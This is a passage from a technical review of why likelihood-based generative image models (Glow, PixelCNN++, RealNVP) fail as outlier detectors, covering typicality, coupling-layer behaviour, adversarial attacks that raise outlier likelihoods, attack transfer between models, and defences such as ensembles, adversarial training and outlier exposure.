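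Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that this explains the house numbers. Such images would have a high density under the model but lie in a region so small that the model almost never generates them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) takes a similar view. Its outlier test, which generalizes the typical-set test, worked well where likelihood had failed. The paper concludes that those failures are not clear evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

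Choi and colleagues tested the idea on Glow, scoring each image by its latent vector's distance from the shell. The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of plain likelihood for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images to detect | Likelihood | Distance from the shell |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.075 | 0.744 |
| CelebA faces | 0.756 | 0.229 |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 | 0.938 | 0.123 |

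Testing for typicality fixed detection in the worst case but made it fail in the other two. A score that combined the likelihoods of five Glow models detected the house numbers with an AUROC of 1.00, even though it should not be able to recognize typicality at all. Choi and colleagues call it premature to treat typicality as the sole explanation. The typicality test also has a weakness, because it measures distance from the theoretical shell of radius 55.4, and the photographs do not lie on that shell.

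Another measure of typicality is the size of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. For a standard Gaussian, this equals the distance from the centre, so it is about 55 for typical samples and zero at the peak. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports that this measure detects outliers better than other scores on various benchmarks, despite criticism of the reasoning behind it.

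The typical-set argument explains little about attacked noise. It concerns images that are more likely than real ones, while Pope and colleagues' noise only reached the normal range of likelihoods. A rule that also rejects suspiciously high likelihoods would probably have accepted it too. The argument fits better where a search has produced smooth images with higher likelihoods than the photographs.

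### What the training objective leaves open

Training raises the likelihood of real images. It lowers the likelihood of everything else only indirectly, because total probability is fixed at 1, and this restriction is very weak in an image space.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that for any bounded density, any training set and any finite list of outliers, another density exists that agrees with the first at every training image and is as high as one likes at every outlier. To build it, they keep the original density in balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half of the probability, and move the rest into even smaller balls around the outliers. The density in those balls can be as high as one likes because their volume can be shrunk to keep the total probability at 1.

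Their construction gives zero density to everything else, including unseen real images, so a test set would expose it. Averages over test images cannot reveal a gentler version, which scales a good model's probabilities down by 1% and spreads the freed 1% over a million chosen outliers. The log-likelihood of every real image, seen or unseen, falls by at most 0.015 bits in total over its 3,072 values. Each outlier gets a probability of at least $10^{-8}$, which is about 27 bits in total or 0.009 bits per dimension. These are probabilities of digital images, so the method works for autoregressive models as well as flows.

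A model can also put its peak in the wrong place because it has the wrong shape. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the data lie on both sides of zero and very rarely near it, but the best-fitting single bell curve peaks at zero. An attacker who follows this curve's gradient to raise the likelihood moves into a region with almost no data.

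How far an outlier collection can be from the data and still score well depends on its own entropy. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) splits the average score of any collection $q$ under a model $p_\theta$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The average negative log-likelihood of a collection of images is the collection's entropy plus its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model. The entropy is low for simple, repetitive images. The divergence measures how badly the model fits the collection, and it is never negative. House numbers average 2.389 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, so their entropy can be no higher than that. The divergence would have to exceed 1.075 bits per dimension to make them less likely than photographs, which average 3.464. A model can therefore fit house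 numbers quite badly and still assign them a higher likelihood than photographs.

Uniform noise is at the other extreme, with an entropy of 8. The attack has to lower this entropy as well as improve the fit, and the floor of 3.91 from the counting argument limits how far the attack can go.

### Local pixel correlations

Outliers with high likelihood can therefore exist. Which outliers these are depends on how the network is built and trained. Kirichenko and colleagues studied this question by examining the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow.

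They write the layer with the shift applied first, $y_a = (x_a + t)\odot e^{s}$. The output $-t$ is then effectively a prediction of $x_a$ from the other half of the values, and $x_a + t$ is the prediction error. For one value with error $u$, and with no further layers, the contribution to the log-likelihood is

$$s - \tfrac12 u^2 e^{2s}$$

up to a constant. The first term rewards a large scale, and the second punishes it if the error is large. The best choice is $s = -\log|u|$, which makes the contribution $-\log|u| - \tfrac12$. Halving the prediction error is therefore worth one bit per value. The network earns likelihood by predicting the hidden half of the pixels as accurately as possible.

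In the usual checkerboard arrangement, each hidden pixel is surrounded by visible ones, so a model can predict it from its neighbours in nearly any picture. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as well, and that one trained on ImageNet did the same for faces. The scales were largest in the background and in big patches of one colour, where prediction is easiest. This explains why smooth images score high, whatever they show. PixelCNN has no coupling layers, but it also predicts each value mostly from nearby ones.

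The flow still predicted pixels accurately when it could not use their neighbours. In a three-layer model that predicted one half of the image from the other, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the later layers reconstructed the hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits that were not in the training data. The top of a digit does not determine its bottom that exactly. The later layers could do this because each layer encodes information about one half in the other half, where the next layer can use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

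They then changed the architecture to see whether the effect on outliers would follow:

- With masks that force information through several layers before it can return to the same part of the picture, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. On faces, the model still slightly preferred house numbers.
- Squeezing the prediction network through a bottleneck of 10 or 50 numbers had the same effect on clothing, and the narrower the bottleneck, the less likely the digits became. House numbers again stayed slightly ahead of faces.
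- A RealNVP trained on 1,792 features from an image classifier, instead of on pixels, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.73 when trained on CIFAR-10 and nearly 1 when trained on faces. The corresponding figures for pixels were 0.060 and 0.063.

In another test, a RealNVP trained to give CIFAR-10 images a high likelihood and faces a low one separated the two easily, so the architecture can do this. But it still gave images of house numbers about as high a likelihood as CIFAR-10 images.

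*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* supports the emphasis on architecture. It found the reversal mainly in PixelCNN, RealNVP and Glow, which use convolutions or coupling layers. The reversal also occurred, but less severely, in MAF and BNAF, two more flexible flows built from dense networks.

These experiments explain ordinary outliers well. They also explain searches that end in smooth images, since smoother images are easier to predict, but they don't explain the attacked noise. A score of 4.2 bits per dimension means that the model gives each value a probability of about 1 in 18, as a geometric mean. Neighbouring values in uniform noise are unrelated, and remain nearly so after changes of up to 8 levels, so they don't contain enough information to predict a value that well. The attack must be exploiting the network's outputs on inputs unlike any training image, by moving each value towards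 the network's prediction while also changing the predictions.

Using features instead of pixels does not protect a detector from attack either. The industrial detectors CFlow and FastFlow work on features, and PGD defeated both.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a model without any error might not rank outliers low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue this from the change-of-variables formula in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Re-encoding images with an invertible function divides each image's density by the factor by which the function stretches volume at that image. This changes the density without losing any information. For example, a brightness curve that doubles the spacing between dark tones lowers the log-density of an entirely dark picture by 1 bit per dimension, which is nearly as large as the likelihood advantage of house numbers over photographs.

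Le Lan and Dinh prove that if a distribution has positive density everywhere on a convex region, then for almost any continuous score, some reparameterization makes the density equal the score at every point. Changing a single coordinate is enough. A reparameterization can also make the density constant, so that neither a threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish between points.

Their second result is that in two or more dimensions, for any inlier and any outlier, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of the two while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. It works by rotating a small region where the probability is uniform. So mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, as a flow does, doesn't determine which images end up near the centre.

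They illustrate the problem with 15,625 random pixels. Nearly all are some shade of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the black ones are spread over a volume 1,000 times as large, so black and white have almost the same density, around $10^{-3}$, while the grey has a density of $10^{-4}$. A detector with perfect knowledge of the distribution would flag the grey pixels and accept the white ones.

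The proofs apply to densities, and so to flows. They don't apply directly to autoregressive models, which assign probabilities to digital images, because relabeling the images doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh argue that someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same, for instance by choosing the number of brightness levels, and that this choice affects the probabilities in a similar way.

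Their results show that a better density model is not guaranteed to be a safer filter. They do not show that pixel values are a bad choice of coordinates. They also do not describe the attack, since someone who submits an image to a detector can change the image but usually not the detector's coordinates.

### Numerical failure of the inverse

The change-of-variables formula requires an invertible map. Coupling layers are invertible in exact arithmetic, but computers round. If a layer multiplies a value by 0.1, the inverse divides by 0.1 and makes any rounding error ten times as large. Inverting ten such layers multiplies the error by $10^{10}$, while single-precision numbers hold only about seven significant digits.

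Behrmann and colleagues mapped images through a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and back, then checked whether the images were unchanged. Photographs from CIFAR-10 and pictures of house numbers came back almost the same. The reconstruction error was infinite for all of the uniform and Gaussian noise images, 39% of pictures from Tiny ImageNet, 37% of textures and 25% of photographs of places. A Residual Flow, whose layers have a built-in limit on how much they can stretch or shrink distances, had no infinite errors on any of these collections.

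The training objective explains the pattern. The log-determinant term penalizes very small singular values, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, and the base term penalizes very large ones. Together they keep the map stable near the training images, but nothing constrains the singular values further away. Behrmann and colleagues also prove that coupling layers with rescaling have no overall limit on their sensitivity, because the sensitivity includes the product of one half of the input and the slope of the scale, and the input can be arbitrarily large. Additive layers have such a limit if the networks inside them do.

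They conclude that likelihoods computed on such images are not meaningful. That may go too far, since the score comes from the forward pass alone, which never performs the unstable division, so it could be close to what exact arithmetic would give even where the inverse fails. But in a two-dimensional example, the density itself came out as undefined in places outside the training region. Repeating the calculation for attacked noise in double precision would show whether the 4.2 comes from the function itself or from rounding error.

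Numerical failure can't be the general explanation, because Glow inverts images of house numbers without trouble and still assigns them higher likelihood than photographs. The ResFlow that Kim and Yoon tested, also a residual flow, does even worse than Glow on house numbers. Whether numerical failure explains the results for noise is still an open question. Tiny singular values lower the log-determinant, so they may be part of the reason Glow gives noise such low likelihood, and an attack could raise that likelihood just by moving to a nearby image where the map's singular values are larger. Running the noise attack on a residual flow would test this. If a budget of 8 raised the likelihood much less there than on Glow, instability would be a likely cause of Glow's weakness.

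Glow can also fail to properly reconstruct images that are almost real. Behrmann and colleagues found such images by searching within the rounding noise around a real image, changing each value by less than one brightness step. These failures may also have contributed to the unstable scores that Pope and colleagues saw when they lowered the likelihood of photographs.

### A fault of the model or of the true density

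These explanations disagree about whether outliers such as house numbers really have a high density under the distribution of the training images, or only under the learned model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the density is high only under the model.

Their main reason is that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, however many samples they took. The true density of such an image should therefore be zero, and a model that assigns it a high density is wrong. If the model were perfect and the two distributions didn't overlap, the likelihood threshold would separate them completely.

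They add that the opposite view has awkward consequences. If the distributions overlap, no detector can separate them without error. A wrong model can even detect outliers better than a perfect one. For example, if the outliers follow a known density $q$, a false model proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$ ranks images by the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible test by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The true density $p$ generally does worse.

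Both consequences are logically possible. The unavoidable error could be too small to notice, and a detector that knows the outliers in advance ought to beat one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues prove that no score works against every kind of outlier, even with perfect knowledge of the real distribution. One can always build an outlier distribution with the same distribution of scores as real images by concentrating on some of the images that share each score.

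Le Lan and Dinh dispute the assumption of no overlap. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to real images makes their density positive everywhere, and human intuition about where a high-dimensional distribution ends is unreliable. But a positive density can still be tiny, so overlap alone would not make house numbers more likely than photographs.

Data cannot settle even the case of attacked noise, which seems clearer because no camera pointed at an animal or a vehicle would produce it. As the coarse grid example showed, a distribution could place high-density images within reach of every noise image while giving them almost no total probability, and no sample of photographs would ever contain one. We judge that attacked noise has a lower true density because we know how photographs are made.

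An experiment could separate the two explanations if the true density were known:

1. Take a trained generative model with exact likelihood and treat it as the truth.
2. Draw a large training set from it and train a second model, of a different design, on these samples.
3. Attack noise under the second model, and score the result under the first.
4. Attack noise under the first model directly.
5. Repeat with larger training sets.

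If the altered noise scores well under the second model but remains very unlikely under the first, the attack has exploited an error in learning, and the gap should shrink as the training set grows. If step 4 also produces noise that scores like real samples, even perfect learning would give no protection. The result would only partly carry over to photographs, because the first model is also a neural network and may behave oddly far from its samples. Using several different models as the true distribution would reduce that risk.

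The Gaussian example is a small case of the second outcome, since its density was the true one and not learned. A step of length 0.1 removed 50 of the 50.5 nats. But the altered point, with a deviation of 1 along the first axis and almost none along the second, is an ordinary sample from that Gaussian. It counts as an outlier only for someone who judges by how far it moved. For noise, a viewer who compares the two pictures judges in the same way, and would say that both are still noise.

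## Whether an attack on one model works on another

An attacker often lacks the weights of a detector's model, and so usually trains a substitute on similar images, attacks the substitute, and submits the resulting image to the detector. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that an image crafted to score well under one model also scores well under another.

Some attacks exploit tendencies that most image models share, especially the tendency to assign higher likelihoods to smooth images. Smoothing an outlier should raise its likelihood under nearly any of these models. Other attacks exploit the unusual ways one trained network responds to inputs unlike its training data. A second network will respond differently to such inputs, so these attacks should raise the likelihood only slightly under it.

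For a small step, one can estimate how much carries over. Let $g^A$ and $g^B$ be the gradients of the log-likelihood under models A and B. If the attacker moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that A's gradient suggests, the gain under B is about

$$\alpha \sum_i g^B_i\,\text{sign}(g^A_i)$$

If the entries of the two gradients behave like pairs of normally distributed variables with correlation $\rho$, this sum is $\rho$ times the gain from an equal step along B's own gradient. A correlation of 0.3 therefore gives 30% of that gain, and if the gradients are unrelated, the attack does no better than a random change.

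When Pope and colleagues attacked noise images, the likelihood probably rose more because of peculiarities of Glow than because of smoothing. If a model penalized only the squared difference between each value and the average of its eight neighbours, changes of up to 8 levels could remove about a fifth of the penalty on uniform noise. In the Gaussian comparison made earlier, the attack on Glow removed 82%. The part that smoothing doesn't explain might not be specific to one network, though, because two Glow models of the same design may respond to noise in similar ways.

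### One network, two solvers

An attack should transfer most easily between two ways of computing the same model's likelihood. Arvinte and colleagues attacked their diffusion model using a fast solver, then re-scored the results with an accurate one. The accurate solver drew new random vectors for its volume estimate, so an attack could not succeed just by exploiting one particular draw.

Near a photograph, the search raised the log-density per dimension by 1.39 nats as measured by the fast solver and by 1.16 as measured by the accurate one, so 83% of the gain remained. Smaller gains could disappear. When the search also rewarded fine detail, the fast solver measured a rise of 0.03 and the accurate one a fall of 0.15. For all four weights of that reward that were compared, the fast solver overstated the log-density by 0.11 to 0.55.

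Arvinte and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer from fast to accurate solvers, which is fair for the larger gains. But both solvers approximate the same function of the same network, so an attack that loses a sixth of its gain between them will probably lose more on a network with different weights.

### Five networks of the same design

Choi and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained five models independently on the same data, with different starting weights, and combined their likelihoods $p_1, \dots, p_5$ into one score:

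$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \operatorname{mean}_m\big[\log p_m(x)\big] - \operatorname{Var}_m\big[\log p_m(x)\big]$$

WAIC stands for Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, a quantity from Bayesian statistics. A low score marks an outlier. The first term raises the score of images that have a high average likelihood under the models, and the second lowers the score of images whose likelihood varies between models.

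The table gives the score's AUROC for detecting inputs altered by the single-step fast gradient sign method. The models were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST).

| Training images | One model's likelihood | WAIC, five models | Rate term of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single model assigned practically every attacked input a higher likelihood than every real image, but the ensemble separated the two groups perfectly. The simplest explanation is that the attack raised the likelihood under one model and did much less under the others. The same ensemble was less reliable on ordinary outliers. For models trained on clothing, the ensemble score, WAIC, detected unaltered handwritten digits with an AUROC of only 0.766, up from 0.423 for one model. We would expect these results if the attack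 exploited quirks of one network, while the models all tended to assign high likelihood to the digits.

An example with Glow's numbers shows why an attack that doesn't transfer fails so badly. Suppose five Glows all give a noise image 11 bits per dimension, and an attack lowers this to 4.2 under one of them without affecting the others. The average is then 9.64, and any sensible threshold would still reject the image. The standard deviation between the models is 2.72 bits per dimension, or about 5,800 nats over the whole image, so the variance is about 34 million. If the score uses nats per image, this variance makes the noise look far more unusual than it did before the attack. The mean alone would also have been enough to reject the image, so we can't tell from the perfect AUROC whether the variance term was needed.

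#### Why the result may not carry over to Glow

The attacked models were variational autoencoders, which give only a lower bound on the likelihood. In these models, an encoder network summarizes the image in a short code and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. Choi and colleagues computed the bound from 16 random codes per image. If the encoder handles a strange input badly, the bound can fall far below the model's true likelihood, a gap that exact-likelihood models don't have. The four other models may have given the attacked inputs low scores because their encoders failed, even though the inputs' true likelihoods under those models were higher.

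The last column of the table shows that the rate term from a single network detected the attacked inputs perfectly. This term is the part of the bound that measures how far the encoder's codes for an image depart from the model's prior distribution over codes. Choi and colleagues explain that the attack mainly improved the reconstruction part of the bound, which is larger. An attack this crude may be easy to catch with any second measurement, even one from the same network.

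They did use Glow for CIFAR-10, where WAIC worked well on ordinary outliers. It raised the AUROC for faces from 0.756 to 0.997, though it left upside-down photographs at 0.504. But they report no attacked inputs for Glow. They also don't state the attack's step size, its starting images, or which of the five autoencoders it targeted.

### An attacker who targets the whole ensemble

Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the ensemble. Such an attacker would put the detector's score directly into the objective. Write $\ell_m$ for the log-likelihood of the altered image $x+d$ under model $m$, and $\bar\ell$ for the average over $M$ models:

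$$\max_{d \in S}\ \ \bar\ell - \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\ell_m - \bar\ell\big)^2$$

Every part of this is differentiable, so projected gradient descent works as before, at $M$ times the cost per step. The gradient is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[1 - 2(\ell_m - \bar\ell)\big]\,\nabla \ell_m$$

The bracket is each model's weight. It is negative for any model whose log-likelihood exceeds the average by more than half a nat. The search then lowers the likelihood under that model and raises it under those with lower values. When the models disagree by hundreds of nats, the search first brings their log-likelihoods closer together and only later raises them all. An attacker who finds this too slow can start with the average alone and add the variance penalty gradually.

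It should not be hard to make five models' scores agree with 3,072 pixel values to adjust, but raising them all within a small budget is harder. If the five gradients are uncorrelated and equally large, a step that raises all five scores equally gains only $1/\sqrt5$, or 45%, of what it could gain against a single model. For noise under Glow, this would cut the gain from 6.8 bits per dimension to about 3.0, leaving the image at 8.0 and easy to reject. If each pair of gradients had a correlation of 0.5, the share would rise to 77%, and the image would end near 5.7. By the same arithmetic, multiplying the budget by 2.2 would restore the full gain even with uncorrelated gradients. These estimates are rough because they assume the log-likelihood changes linearly over the whole attack, but they suggest that an ensemble increases the budget an attack needs without preventing it.

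The closest precedent is discouraging for defenders. Uesato and colleagues found that a PixelCNN detected almost all attacks that targeted only a classifier, but none that also optimized the PixelCNN's likelihood. WAIC's perfect AUROC was also measured against an attack that ignored part of the detector.

### How closely likelihoods agree across models

There is much more evidence on unattacked images. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, trained Glow models on different collections, including Tiny Images, a large and varied set of small pictures, and compared how the models ranked the same images. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

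| Scores compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Glows trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers or Tiny Images | Above 0.96 for every pair |
| Full Glow and a small Glow that sees only separate 8 by 8 patches | Above 0.95 |
| Glow and a histogram of differences between pixels and their neighbours | Above 0.83 |
| Glows trained on clothing and on handwritten digits | 0.85 |
| The same pair with fully connected layers instead of convolutions | −0.2 |

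A Glow trained only on house numbers therefore ranks pictures almost exactly as one trained only on animals and vehicles does. An attacker could exploit this ranking without the detector's training data. The last row suggests that the agreement depends on the convolutions, so an attack built on it might fail against a fully connected model. However, the fully connected model in that row fitted its own data much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9.

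Schirrmeister and colleagues also ran a gradient search on Glow itself. Their Glow divides its latent vector into three parts, and the last part, with 768 values, carries most of the information about an image's overall shape. They held this part fixed and adjusted the other 2,304 values to raise the likelihood. The resulting images kept their overall shape, but their fine detail blurred. The first two parts also account for most of the differences in likelihood between images, and Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers rank images very similarly by those parts' contributions. The blurred images should therefore score well under both models, though the experiment did not check this. For the last part's contribution alone, the correlation between Glows trained on different datasets averaged only 0.26.

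#### Between a flow and an autoregressive model

The likelihoods from Glow and PixelCNN++ have not been correlated with each other directly, but Serrà and colleagues compared each with the size of the losslessly compressed image. Across twelve image collections, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was −0.90 to −0.94 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and −0.94 to −0.96 for PixelCNN++, depending on the compressor. Yoon and colleagues found the same link with their own models.

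Two scores that both follow a third closely must also follow each other. If their correlations with it are $a$ and $b$, their own correlation is at least

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If both models scored the same images, the PNG correlations of −0.94 and −0.96 imply a correlation of at least 0.81 between the models. For models trained on clothing, where both PNG correlations are −0.77, the minimum is only 0.19. The image collections ranged from constant colours to pure noise, which makes high correlations easy to reach, so the models could agree less on ordinary photographs.

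The two kinds of model also make the same mistakes. Serrà and colleagues tested both on eleven outlier collections and found that the models' AUROCs differed by at most 0.056. They told Schirrmeister and colleagues in correspondence that they had used training images to represent real data. But Schirrmeister and colleagues used unseen images for nine pairs of collections and found differences of at most 0.055. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reports that Glow, like PixelCNN++, fails most clearly when trained on CIFAR-10 or LSUN.

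Serrà and colleagues divided noise images into square blocks and replaced each block with its average colour. Larger blocks gave higher likelihoods under Glow, a flow model, and PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, behaved similarly. This method uses no gradient and destroys the original noise, but it shows that a change based on smoothness can carry over from a flow to an autoregressive model.

#### Why agreement on ordinary images is not enough

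A high correlation between two models' scores is weak evidence that small gradient steps on one will work on the other. Suppose two models share a slope of 1 nat per brightness level over a range of 1,000 levels, and each adds its own wave with an amplitude of 10 nats and a period of 6 levels. Across the whole range, their scores have a correlation above 0.999. But the wave's steepest slope is about 10 nats per level, so a gradient search on the first model follows the wave. Within 3 levels, the search can gain 20 nats from the wave and 3 from the shared slope, and only the gain from the shared slope carries over to the second model.

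This may also reconcile the agreement between Glows with the success of WAIC on house numbers. Choi and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of house numbers is very sensitive to a model's starting weights and design, which seems to conflict with correlations above 0.96. But models can rank images in the same order and still assign them different likelihoods. If likelihoods vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension, a correlation of 0.98 allows typical differences between models of 0.1, or about 210 nats per image. The square of that is about 45,000, while the average photograph has a log-likelihood of only about −7,200 nats. A variance penalty can therefore be large even when the disagreements behind it barely affect the correlation.

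### Transfer between other kinds of detector

Yoon and colleagues tested transfer directly by taking the worst-case outliers their search found against one detector and scoring them with the others, for both house numbers and faces. The matrix they discuss covers detectors based on classifiers, learned features and an autoencoder, and gives no direct evidence on transfer between Glow and PixelCNN++.

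Outliers that fooled one detector more often fooled another if the two had similar designs. Four of the detectors (GOOD, ACET, CEDA and OE) are classifiers with the same structure, and two others (SSD and CSI) both use features learned without labels. Attacks often transferred poorly between different designs. For example, OE and CSI each detected the outliers that had fooled the other.

Two detectors, NAE and MD, accepted outliers found by attacking many of the other detectors. NAE is an autoencoder trained as an energy-based model, and is the closest to a density model in this group. MD measures distances between a classifier's internal features. They may have accepted these outliers because they accept many generated images, rather than because they share weaknesses with the other detectors. In the direct attacks with generated images, they had the lowest AUROCs of the eleven stronger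 detectors on both collections, between 0.005 and 0.169. Measuring transfer would require comparing how often they accept the selected images with how often they accept generated images that no search had selected.

If the pattern extends to exact-likelihood models, an attack should transfer easily between two Glow models and less easily from Glow to PixelCNN++. Glow and PixelCNN++ have very different architectures, but both rely on nearby pixels. That is probably enough for the blurred, nearly uniform images that the search found against each model to work on the other.

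### The missing test between flows and autoregressive models

No published experiment appears to have optimized an outlier against a flow and scored it with an autoregressive model, or the reverse. It would need little beyond existing models. For an outlier $x$, let $d_A$ be the change found by attacking model A and $d_B$ the change found by attacking B with the same budget. The share of the gain that transfers from A to B is

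$$T = \frac{\log p_B(x+d_A) - \log p_B(x)}{\log p_B(x+d_B) - \log p_B(x)}$$

A useful experiment would attack noise under one Glow, then score it under a second Glow with different starting weights, under RealNVP and under PixelCNN++, with random changes of the same size as a control. If $T$ is near zero between the two Glows, the attack depends on the weights of one network. If $T$ is high for the second Glow and RealNVP but drops for PixelCNN++, the weakness comes from the design of flows. The existing evidence suggests a high $T$ for attacks that end in smooth images. For noise within 8 levels, smoothing can explain a modest amount of transfer, but the evidence gives no firm basis for predicting more.

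Transfer between models would matter most for attacks on the original PixelCNN, whose softmax output makes part of the gradient unavailable. An attacker could build the attack on PixelCNN++, which has a complete gradient, and would then need only the real detector's scores to check the result.

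## Defences and how far they have been tested

The PixelCNN detector of Uesato and colleagues caught 99.7% of attacked photographs, but none once the attack also optimized the PixelCNN's likelihood. A defence therefore needs testing against an attack designed to defeat it. Few of the defences proposed for exact-likelihood models have been tested this way, although for most of them the objective for such an attack is easy to write down.

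### Training on attacked photographs

Pope and colleagues adapted adversarial training, a standard defence for classifiers, to Glow. During training they attacked each batch of photographs with 10 PGD steps and a budget of 8 to lower the likelihood, then updated the model to raise the likelihood of the result. One version of the model saw only attacked photographs. The other saw clean and attacked ones in equal numbers, which they call hybrid adversarial training. It amounts to minimizing

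$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{NLL}(x) + \max_{d\in S}\text{NLL}(x+d)\Big]$$

The table gives the average score of test photographs in bits per dimension, after a new likelihood-lowering attack on each model.

| Budget | CIFAR-10, attacked only | CIFAR-10, hybrid | Bedrooms, attacked only | Bedrooms, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
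| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 16 | – | – | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 32 | – | – | 7.7 | 8.1 |

On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the hybrid model scored 3.6 bits per dimension, compared with 3.4 for ordinary training. On attacked photographs it scored 5.9, while the ordinary Glow averaged 2.0 million. On clean bedroom photographs, the hybrid model scored 0.5 bits per dimension worse than the ordinary one. The test attacks ran for 32 or 40 steps, so the models learned to resist more than a 10-step attack.

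A filter would still raise false alarms. If the hybrid model's scores spread about as widely as those of Uesato and colleagues' PixelCNN, a threshold that rejects 1% of clean photographs would sit near 5.3, and the average photograph attacked with a budget of 8 would fail it. Better training can only partly fix this. If an attacker adds a random whole number between −8 and 8 to every value, the result has, apart from clipping, an entropy of at least $\log_2 17 \approx 4.1$ bits per dimension. No model can average less than that on such images, and a real attack does more damage than a random one. Loosening the threshold to accept attacked photographs would also make it easier to get noise accepted.

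#### Does it protect against raised likelihoods?

Pope and colleagues report likelihood-raising attacks only on ordinarily trained models. Their supplement gives the settings for those attacks but no results for the two defended versions.

Their Gaussian analysis helps to predict what would happen. For a Gaussian with equal variance $\sigma^2$ in all $n$ directions, they show that a round of adversarial training keeps the mean and multiplies the variance by $1+\alpha$. With the attack's length $\epsilon$ measured in units of $\sigma$ and $n$ large, their formula simplifies to

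$$1+\alpha \approx \Big(1+\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt n}\Big)^2$$

Every slope of the log-likelihood shrinks by the factor $1+\alpha$, and the fit to clean data gets worse. If the attack length stays at a tenth of the typical distance from the mean, ten rounds cut the sensitivity to 15% of its original value and worsen the fit by 0.76 bits per dimension.

This does not help a filter. The likelihood of an image under such a Gaussian depends only on its distance from the mean, and training does not move the mean. The ranking of images therefore stays the same, as does the distance threshold for any given false positive rate. Each step gains the attacker fewer nats, but fewer are needed to cross the threshold, so the required budget does not change.

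When variances are unequal, refitting a filter to attacked samples can even make it worse. In the earlier example, the variances were 1 and 0.0001, and an outlier deviated by 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, so its penalty was 50.5 nats. A likelihood-lowering attack of length 0.1 pushes real samples along the second axis. Refitting the Gaussian to these samples raises its standard deviation along that axis from 0.01 to about 0.11. The outlier's penalty then drops to about 0.9 nats, and it passes the filter without any attack.

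Pope and colleagues generated images from a version of Glow trained only on attacked photographs and scored them with the ordinary Glow model. The ordinary model gave these images about as low a likelihood as it gave attacked photographs. The retrained model had apparently learned the attack pattern as part of what images look like.

Glow could still gain some protection, since uniform noise must average at least 8 bits per dimension under the hybrid model too. If an attack could lower that figure by no more than it can raise the figure for photographs, which is 2.3 bits per dimension at a budget of 8, the noise would stay at 5.7 or above and a strict threshold would reject it. But training flattens the likelihood only around photographs, and the objective does not constrain its slope around noise. Running the 100-step noise attack on the hybrid model would show whether the protection holds.

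### Training on outliers

A more direct approach is to show the model outliers and penalize it for liking them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned it for two epochs using pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the web, and the margin loss

$$\max\{0,\ \gamma + \text{NLL}(x_{\text{in}}) - \text{NLL}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

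with $\gamma$ equal to the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier's NLL exceeds the real image's by $\gamma$. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) adds the same loss to a RealNVP for mobile robots.

These are the AUROCs of the PixelCNN++ on outliers of kinds it was not fine-tuned on, without any attack:

| Outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
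| SVHN house numbers | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.764 | 0.909 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rademacher noise | 0.442 | 0.565 |

The detector improves greatly on house numbers but remains poor. To catch 95% of them, it would have to reject 87% of real photographs.

The last row, for Rademacher noise, is more worrying. Each value in this noise takes one of two levels at random. Before fine-tuning, the model gave it a higher likelihood than photographs in more than half of all pairs, and fine-tuning barely helped. Its entropy is only 1 bit per dimension, so the bound that keeps uniform noise unlikely does not apply. If the two levels are the ends of the pixel range, PixelCNN++ may also give them a high likelihood because the probability of each end level includes a whole tail of the predicted distribution. An attacker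 with a large perturbation budget could push noise towards two levels without computing a gradient.

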